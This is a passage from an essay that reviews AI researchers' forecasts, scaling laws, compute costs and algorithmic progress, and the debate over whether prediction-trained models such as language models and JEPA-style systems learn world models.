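- Does intelligence need compact causal models of the world, and can deep learning produce them?
- Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
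- Must a system learn by acting on the world, and can deep learning support that?

The optimists thought it plausible that the basic insights had already been found and that the remaining progress would come from much more computation and ordinary engineering. Some expected new skills such as reasoning to appear as networks grew. The pessimists thought essential insights were missing. They rarely believed that data and computing power alone would bring new skills, and they regarded scaling as infeasible or wasteful. Few on either side were certain, and they differed mainly in how likely they thought each outcome was.

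The interviews show that the optimistic case for scale had serious defenders among researchers before GPT-3 was public, but they can't show which side was larger. The interviewer chose people from different disciplines and levels of seniority to get a variety of arguments, so another equally good sample could have had a different balance. The questions also encouraged the 25 experts to express doubts. For example, the interviewer asked what deep learning would never be able to do.

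### How the 2016 milestones turned out

If researchers before GPT-3 systematically underrated deep learning, the dates they forecast for AI milestones in the surveys should have been too late. The next table lists six of the 32 milestones, with the date by which the combined forecasts gave each a 50 percent chance. Levermore (2023) judged whether AI had publicly reached each one by February 2023.

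| Milestone | Even odds by | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | early 2022 | No |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Recognise a new object after one labelled picture | 2025 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | No |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | No |
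| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | about 2060 | No |

On average the researchers did well. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be reached by then, and he counted ten that had been reached. He also computed a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, and would have done worse if all their forecasts had been 1.5 times later or sooner.

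The average hides errors in both directions. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and game playing. For Python coding, his method rounded the forecast down to a 10 percent chance of success by the time of the check, so when AI succeeded, the forecast received a penalty of (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, which is close to the maximum. Half the researchers who named a date for laundry thought it would be feasible within five and a half years, but it wasn't.

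Levermore scored the essay forecast a month before GPT-4 appeared. GPT-4 could write a good essay, about three years ahead of the forecast. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a repost of the analysis, he declined to update the scores for GPT-4 because that would have broken his own criteria. The largest errors were in mathematics. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, more than 30 years before the forecast date for publishable theorems. That milestone required machines to work unaided, and Marcus gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, so a strict judge might not count it as met. Even so, 2060 is no longer a plausible forecast for that milestone, nor is 2050 for a student contest.

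The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too pessimistic about AI's progress on language, code and proofs, but too optimistic about robots handling clothes.

### Opinion after GPT-3

GPT-3 barely changed researchers' forecasts, which suggests that most had not been waiting for evidence that scale works. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared three rounds of the same survey. The forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as defined in 2016, moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds. It then moved to 2047 in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even then, respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem.

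The 2023 round repeated the question about inputs, and respondents no longer rated hardware and algorithms equally. They thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most, and placed algorithms and researcher effort at the bottom. This looks like a shift towards scale, but Grace and colleagues pointed out that all five inputs still seemed important to respondents, and that suspiciously many people had answered 0 or 100 percent, perhaps because they misunderstood the question.

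Surveys did not address scaling directly until 2025, five years after GPT-3. That year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a survey of 475 people in the field alongside a report by a panel of 24 senior researchers. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia, and about a fifth were students. Of those surveyed, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general.

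This is the best single piece of evidence that most researchers doubted scaling, but it dates from 2025, years after GPT-3. By then, "current approaches" included chatbots trained on human judgements and models that reason at length before they answer. Someone who doubted that scaling these would be enough would presumably have doubted the much weaker systems of 2018 too. Scepticism is also unlikely to have been rarer when there was less evidence for scaling.

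The two surveys sampled different populations, which weakens the inference. AAAI represents the whole of AI, including people who have spent their careers on logic and planning, while Grace and colleagues had surveyed authors at machine learning conferences. AAAI's respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 61.8 percent of these, about 160 people, thought that human-level reasoning would require symbolic techniques for at least half of the system. They had picked a topic where symbolic methods have a long history, and it isn't clear what half of a system would mean. AAAI warned about self-selection in its questions on robots and embodiment, which only 31 percent answered.

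The weaknesses AAAI researchers identified in 2025 would have been familiar before GPT-3. According to The Decoder, they included poor long-term planning, no ability to learn continuously, no structured memory of past episodes, and gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

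## The minority case for scale and the objection from cost

A minority of researchers expected scale to take deep learning much further, and they had measurements to support this view before GPT-3. Critics rarely disputed the measurements but objected that the gains would soon cost too much and that human design deserved more of the credit.

### Predictable error

The broadest early measurements came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained leading networks on portions of a large dataset, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size that worked best on each portion. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

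In all four areas, error followed a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed amount always cut the error by the same fraction. With m training examples:

error = α × m^β

The exponent β is negative and sets how quickly the error falls as the data grows. For translation it was about −0.128, so ten times as much data cut the error by about 25 percent. Theorists had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. With an exponent of −0.5, the same increase in data would have cut the error by 68 percent.

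Better network designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. This weakened the case for waiting for a new idea, because a new design seemed to give a one-off gain while more data kept helping. But Hestness and colleagues expected each curve to flatten eventually, at a level of error that no amount of data could remove. Their tasks were also narrow, and a falling error rate in translation is weak evidence about general AI.

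### The Bitter Lesson and OpenAI's bet

The best-known argument for scale appeared in March 2019, when Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thought researchers kept making the mistake of working as if they would always have the same amount of computing power, which made building in human knowledge look like one of the only ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, he argued, and within a few years the methods that can use more of it outperform the rest.

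The general methods Sutton had in mind were search and learning. His essay did not defend language models or claim that making existing networks larger would be enough.

Two days before Sutton's essay, OpenAI announced a profit-making arm and explained that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. In February 2020, MIT Technology Review described a range of opinion on how to reach general AI, from the belief that the necessary techniques already existed and only needed to be scaled up and assembled to the expectation that an entirely new paradigm would be needed. Most researchers were somewhere in between, but OpenAI was firmly at the scaling end.

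### The scaling law for language models

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish expressed the bet on scale as a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens.

They measured the loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.30 and 50 percent gives 0.69. The overall loss is the average over all the words or word fragments.

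When data and training time were plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16 percent. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion, so the typical probability of the correct next token rises from about 10 percent to 14.5 percent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

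These returns were poor, but they showed no sign of stopping. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to use more computation. For a tenfold increase, they recommended making the model about five times larger but only doubling the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, this rule led to large models such as GPT-3.

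The same paper, which was the best evidence for scaling, also suggested that scaling might soon reach a limit. Two of its formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformers might reach their maximum performance there, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. By their rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, a little over a third of the computation at the conjectured limit.

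### Why a falling loss doesn't predict abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide large changes in a rare skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem. A model that learns addition might raise the probability it gives those answers from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. This lowers its loss on them by 2.3 but the overall loss by only 0.00023, too little to see on a graph.

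An ability can also seem to appear suddenly even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a calculation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it gets the whole calculation right 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that rises to 60 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which new technologies are behind it. A critic could therefore accept the scaling law and still doubt that it led to general AI.

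The law predicted loss well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. Abilities were harder to predict. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

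Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training on text, can improve a model without changing this measure of loss.

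### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, Rodney Brooks (2019) argued in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. Engineers had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also chose the network for each problem and built the training sets. Brooks thought it was "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

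He thought image networks needed more built-in knowledge. One network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he wrote, because they know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Brooks also predicted that making a network learn to handle an object's position, rather than building that ability into its design, would increase the computation needed for learning by "many orders of magnitude". That prediction soon proved wrong. In October 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer, without convolutions, to images. After training on very large datasets, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks and took less computation to train. But Brooks's broader point about human design still held, because people had designed the transformer too.

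Brooks reported that at a National Academy of Science workshop on deep learning the previous week, designing structure into systems had been much more popular than Sutton's approach. He associated Sutton's view with newer entrants to AI. This is one person's impression of one meeting, but it fits the other evidence that Sutton's position was not mainstream.

### The argument from cost

Brooks's other main complaint was that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, while chips were improving more slowly than before. In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase.

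Computation that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest training run cost $10 million in 2018 and the price of computation halved every two years, the cost of the largest run would have grown about eightfold a year. It would have passed $5 billion in 2021, $350 billion in 2023 and $20 trillion in 2025, roughly what the US economy produced in 2018.

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, told Wired in December 2019 that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and might already be in the seven figures. He said it could not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford that, so the field would at some point hit a wall.

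Neil Thompson and colleagues made a more detailed case in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, published in July 2020, just after GPT-3. They collected results from more than 1,000 papers and found that progress in five areas, including image classification and translation, had depended heavily on computing power. They expected further progress on the same lines to become unsustainable soon, and thought deep learning would need much more efficient methods. In a 2021 follow-up article, they estimated that halving the error in image classification took more than 500 times as much computation.

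The scaling law implies an even larger increase in computation. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the exponent for computation is about 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation (2²⁰). The two measures of error are different, but the advocates of scale and the cost critics agreed that returns diminish steeply. They disagreed about whether small reductions in error were worth paying for. Ten times the parameters would be far too expensive if a 16 percent cut in loss only made text a little smoother, but companies might pay for them if the cut also brought new abilities, and companies did pay.

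### What happened to the trend

The 3.4-month doubling trend had broken before GPT-3 appeared. The largest system in OpenAI's 2018 analysis was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017 that took about 1,900 petaflop/s-days to train. GPT-3 used only about twice as much. If the trend had continued, the largest run of May 2020 would have used roughly 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Computation and cost kept growing, but more slowly. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The critics were right that tenfold growth could not last, but Pesenti was wrong about what companies would pay. OpenAI's Sam Altman later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum.

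Developers also learned to use computation more efficiently. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and concluded that data should grow as fast as model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. They tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger and had used about the same computation on much less data.

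This corrected Kaplan's advice and was, in a way, good news for scaling. The possible ceiling near a trillion parameters came from letting data grow too slowly, so the reason for expecting it largely disappeared. The correction also made data a more pressing constraint than it had seemed in 2020.

### Computation or better algorithms?

Chinchilla is an example of algorithmic progress, which means getting the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), as cited in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a newer estimate of about sixfold. Computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so it contributes more than algorithmic progress under the older estimate but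 less under the newer one.

Kaplan (2026), by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's total, so training compute for these models grew less than threefold a year. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

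McCandlish, who had led the 2020 study with Kaplan and was also at Anthropic, said the same day that computation was a poorer guide to progress than outsiders expected. He added that computing resources were still an important foundation for AI research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan thought they might still be the field's most important resource.

This supports Brooks on one point, since human ingenuity clearly mattered a great deal. It also fits Thompson's argument that progress would depend on more efficient methods. But it counts against anyone who expected cost to stop deep learning, because developers found those methods without abandoning neural networks. It also doesn't show that AI needed symbols or any other ingredient the critics had named, since "algorithmic progress" includes mundane choices such as how much code to put in the training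 data.

Algorithms and computation are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a large run four times as efficient. Without the large run, the idea would look almost worthless. A real example is the transformer, whose advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At least one new design therefore gave more than the one-off gain that Hestness and colleagues had observed.

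Finding better algorithms can take a lot of computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that developing some innovations requires training large models, while others need many chips but few total operations. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that much of the company's recent speed-up came from extra computing power for experiments. A lab could therefore make most of its progress through algorithms and still depend on scale to find them.

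Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and concludes that almost all the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the initial training. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. The figures show that text prediction was still improving, but not how much of the improvement came from more computation.

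### Second thoughts from scale's early advocates

Sutton never became an advocate of language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He thought they might turn out to be another instance of the bitter lesson, since they rely on human knowledge and could be overtaken by systems that learn from experience. His objection is nearly the opposite of that of Brooks, who wanted more human knowledge built in.

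Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist when it trained GPT-3. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said that models generalise much worse than people. He later clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

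His successor at OpenAI puts more weight on prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the field's techniques as mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

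## Learning to predict the world without labels

Pachocki's view that intelligence comes from training a predictor is close to one that Yann LeCun, now among the best-known critics of language models, defended years before GPT-3. In a December 2016 keynote on "predictive learning" at the NIPS conference, LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that labels supplied by people would never be enough to train an intelligent machine, and that machines would have to learn by predicting what they observe.

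### From common sense to prediction

LeCun's argument started from common sense. *A Path to AI*, his slides for another talk from about the same time, includes the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large." A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that changing "large" to "small" would make "it" mean the suitcase. The reader has to know how objects fit into containers to work this out, because grammar doesn't settle it.

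LeCun said that machines lacked common sense, while people and animals acquire most of it by watching. Babies learn without labelled examples that unsupported objects fall and that hidden objects still exist. According to *Highlights of NIPS 2016* (Ruder, 2016), LeCun defined common sense as the ability to predict any part of the past, present or future from whatever information is available. By this definition, guessing a missing word and predicting where a ball will land are the same kind of skill.

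A machine with this skill could also plan by trying out an action in its model of the world and checking the predicted result before acting. In the abstract for his NIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, LeCun called predictive models a necessary part of this kind of planning.

The remaining step was to show that labels and rewards could not teach a machine all this. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in a slide that Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) describes as one of the field's most popular memes. He gave the following figures for the information in each kind of training.

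| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Cherry | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some samples |
| Supervised | Icing | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised or predictive | The cake itself | Any part of the input from the rest | Millions of bits |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the contest's 1.4 million labels carried about 14 million bits, less than a quarter of a bit for each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters. Hinton had made a similar argument about people, which LeCun quoted: a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain needs something like 100,000 constraints per second, and only the senses supply that many.

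Counting bits overstates the case for learning without labels. AlexNet worked, so a network can be useful even when its labels supply far less than one bit per parameter. Most of the information in a video also concerns details such as the exact texture of the grass, and LeCun himself warned on his slide that the bits from raw input are unreliable. Reinforcement learning researchers objected that rewards need not be so rare. DeepMind showed a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley pointed to a method that learns even from failures, by treating whatever happened as the goal.

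### Who else expected this

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) had already written in *Nature* that they expected unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term. They gave much the same reason, that people discover how the world works without being told the name of every object. They also discussed language models, but mainly as a way to learn useful representations of words, and did not single them out as the future of unsupervised learning.

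The view had prominent supporters but was not a consensus. At the same conference as LeCun's keynote, Andrew Ng predicted that supervised learning would remain the main driver of progress. According to Ruder, Ng ranked second transfer learning, in which a network reuses on one task what it learned on another. GPT-3 later combined transfer learning with learning without labels, since it learned from unlabelled text and people then used it for other tasks.

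When Hinton talked in September 2017 about throwing everything away, he added, according to TOPBOTS, "We clearly don't need all the labeled data." The following year he told Martin Ford that the press had left out the context. In the passage from Ford's book that pbokelly (2019) reproduced, Hinton said he had been talking about the brain, which might not use backpropagation. If it didn't, whatever it used instead would be worth trying in machines. He said he had not meant that researchers should drop backpropagation, "the mainstay of all the deep learning that works".

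Hinton gave this explanation about two years before GPT-3, which was trained with backpropagation but without labels. The explanation therefore wasn't hindsight, and it is a good reason not to count him among those who expected backpropagation to fail.

### Why predicted videos blur and predicted sentences don't

LeCun named the main technical obstacle himself: the world is only partly predictable. Suppose a network watches a car approach a fork and has to draw a later frame. In half the training videos the car turns left, and in the other half it turns right. Take one pixel on the left-hand road, and give it the value 1 if the car is there and 0 if it isn't. If the network predicts the value p, its average squared error is

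½(1 − p)² + ½p²

The expected squared error is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ¼. Predicting either outcome with certainty (p = 0 or p = 1) gives ½. The same is true of the matching pixel on the right-hand road. The frame with the lowest expected error therefore shows a half-transparent car on both roads, which never appears in real footage. When the car could be in many places instead of two, the half-transparent copies merge into a blur.

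A language model that reads "At the fork, the car turned" can give a probability of roughly half to "left" and half to "right" instead of averaging them. It assigns a probability to every token in a fixed list, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2. Its loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each token follows, so it can represent the uncertainty exactly. Nobody could write a similar list of video frames, because even a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

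The finite list can't fully explain this, because the number of possible paragraphs is also astronomical. Language models handle that by predicting one token at a time, and a network can treat video the same way if engineers cut each frame into small pieces. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun said people had tried this and it "doesn't work that well", because many details of a future frame are not present in the earlier ones.

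In 2016 LeCun favoured another solution, adversarial training. One network generates a frame while a second tries to tell it from a real one. An averaged frame looks fake, so the first network has to produce one plausible future. On the slides for *A Path to AI*, he called this "the key to predicting under uncertainty". LeCun's *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (October 2019) has nearly the same heading, but with a question mark added.

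### The part that GPT-3 confirmed

In the 2019 slides, LeCun also wrote that self-supervised learning, the new name for the main part of the cake, "works great" for text and "so-so" for images. Earlier that year he had told an engineering conference that the future was self-supervised learning "with massive amounts of data and very large networks", as Synced reported. GPT-3, which appeared 15 months after that talk, fits the description well. Its successors are still trained first to predict raw text.

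LeCun's forecast about labels was therefore one of the best of the period. He had said that AI lacked a way to learn without them, and when developers used such learning at scale, many of the old weaknesses shrank. Marcus, by contrast, had doubted that it would help much. LeCun was never against scale as such. In a February 2016 lecture, he guessed that computers were about a million times less powerful than the brain, a gap equal to 30 years of progress in chips, and added that computing power was "not the whole story" (LeCun, 2016).

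He was wrong about where prediction would succeed first. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". In the conversation with Manyika, he admitted he had been surprised by how well such a simple form of prediction worked for text.

### Do language models have world models?

LeCun still holds that predicting text can't give a machine a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined the term fairly narrowly, as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Other people use it more loosely. According to 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks.

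LeCun told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions" (quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). Taken literally, this is too strong. 蒋 points out that a chatbot asked about a glass knocked off a table will explain potential energy and stress waves at length, while a five-year-old will just say that it breaks. Both have predicted the consequence. LeCun's claim is more plausible for the fine detail that physical action requires, such as how hard to grip the glass.

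Looking inside a network is a stronger test. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the moves of 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The training data contained only the names of squares, without the rules or any description of the board. The network learned to make legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. Li's team then trained a probe, a second small network that takes the first one's internal activity as input, to predict what was on each of the 64 squares. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when used on an untrained network.

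A probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects, so Li's team edited the network's internal activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to match the new board. They averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on that board, down from 2.68 without the edit. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which makes the board much easier for a probe to read.

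Othello-GPT meets LeCun's definition, at least for a 64-square board, because it tracks the state of the board and updates it after each move. For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is less direct. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, Meta's language model, and that larger versions gave more accurate estimates. This shows that the model holds information about where places are, but not that it can predict what happens when someone acts.

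Other experiments found flawed world models. In 2024 a team on LessWrong examined how Othello-GPT computes the board and found signs of many separate rules, each covering a small area, instead of one general procedure. The same year Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly all the turns the models proposed were possible. But the street map the team reconstructed from a model's answers contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others. When the team closed 1 percent of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

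蒋 blames the taxi result on the models having only verbal descriptions of journeys, but transformers trained on random routes through the same streets, also written as directions, handled detours much better, so that can't be the main cause. Vafa's team saw the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their consistency tests and one trained on championship games did badly. Efficient routes and expert games cover only a narrow part of what is possible, so a network can predict them without keeping track of the rest. Ordinary text has similar gaps because people seldom write down what is obvious.

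A 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues supports LeCun better. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. But when they trained it further to output the forces between the planets, the implied law of gravity was nonsense and varied from one sample to the next. The transformer predicted well without finding anything comparable to LeCun's own example of a good representation, the discovery that the planets, including Earth, circle the Sun. That discovery made the planets' apparent backward motion easy to explain.

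These results refute the claim that predicting sequences of symbols can never produce a world model. They also show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent one. But Othello-GPT and Vafa's networks each learned from a single kind of sequence and were tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about whether the largest language models have coherent world models.

### Predicting in an abstract space

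LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), proposed in 2022. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor takes the representation of the present, along with any action, and estimates the representation of the future. Training compares this estimate with the encoder's output for the real future frame, so the system never generates pixels. If the encoder leaves out the fluttering of leaves, failing to predict it does not add to the training error. LeCun likens this to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without including the position of every molecule.

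The design has an obvious loophole. If the encoder gives the same output for every frame, the predictor will always be right and the system will have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, prevented it with a loss of two parts:

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

Here ẑ is the predicted representation, z is the actual one, and λ sets the weight of R. R is large when the representations don't follow a bell curve, which penalizes the model for giving every frame the same output. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a competing model built on a large pretrained vision network, though only in small simulated tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place.

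The largest test so far comes from LeCun's time at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions into account. To plan, the system samples many possible actions, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of a goal image. It carries out that action, observes the result and replans.

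The team compared it with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts by generating video, on a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in the training data.

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |
| Planning time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

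This is a large difference in favour of predicting representations, but each figure comes from about ten attempts, and JEPA's developers ran the comparison. To their knowledge, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before. They also helped V-JEPA 2 by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks and by manually trying several camera positions until they found one that worked.

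JEPA doesn't fully solve the problem of the fork. The encoder can ignore leaves, but a driver needs to know which way the other car will turn. If the representation keeps that information, a predictor's single answer will again be a compromise between two futures. *V-JEPA 2* makes a single prediction. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes one remedy, an extra variable whose value selects one of the possible futures. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate proposal despite its name, has the predictor output a probability distribution instead. According to the review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far studied that idea only in theory and in toy experiments.

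### Video world models in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he said its goal was to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Tech Times reported that it had about a dozen staff and no product in June 2026. LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path towards human intelligence.

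Meanwhile, the approach he rejects has improved a great deal. Today's video generators mostly use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until one sharp video is left. Like adversarial training, this produces one plausible future instead of an average of many. In August 2025 DeepMind announced Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can walk around in for several minutes. The next month Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind described Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play and then practised inside its own predictions. It was the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself, though it succeeded in fewer than one game in a hundred.

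LeCun told MIT Technology Review that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail". Genie 3 and Dreamer 4 make that claim hard to defend as a general rule. He was still making the case in September 2026. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reports that he called pixel prediction a false problem in a talk at a computer vision conference. A better argument for his view is that a generated video can look right and still be wrong. Assran and colleagues observe that researchers often judge video generators on how faithful and good-looking their output is, and seldom on whether anyone can plan with it.

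*From Generation to Simulation* cites a study which found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct what it has already seen, makes its internal representations useful for choosing actions. That fits LeCun's 2016 argument very well, but it doesn't show whether JEPA or the generators are the better approach, since a generator that produces future frames is also predicting.

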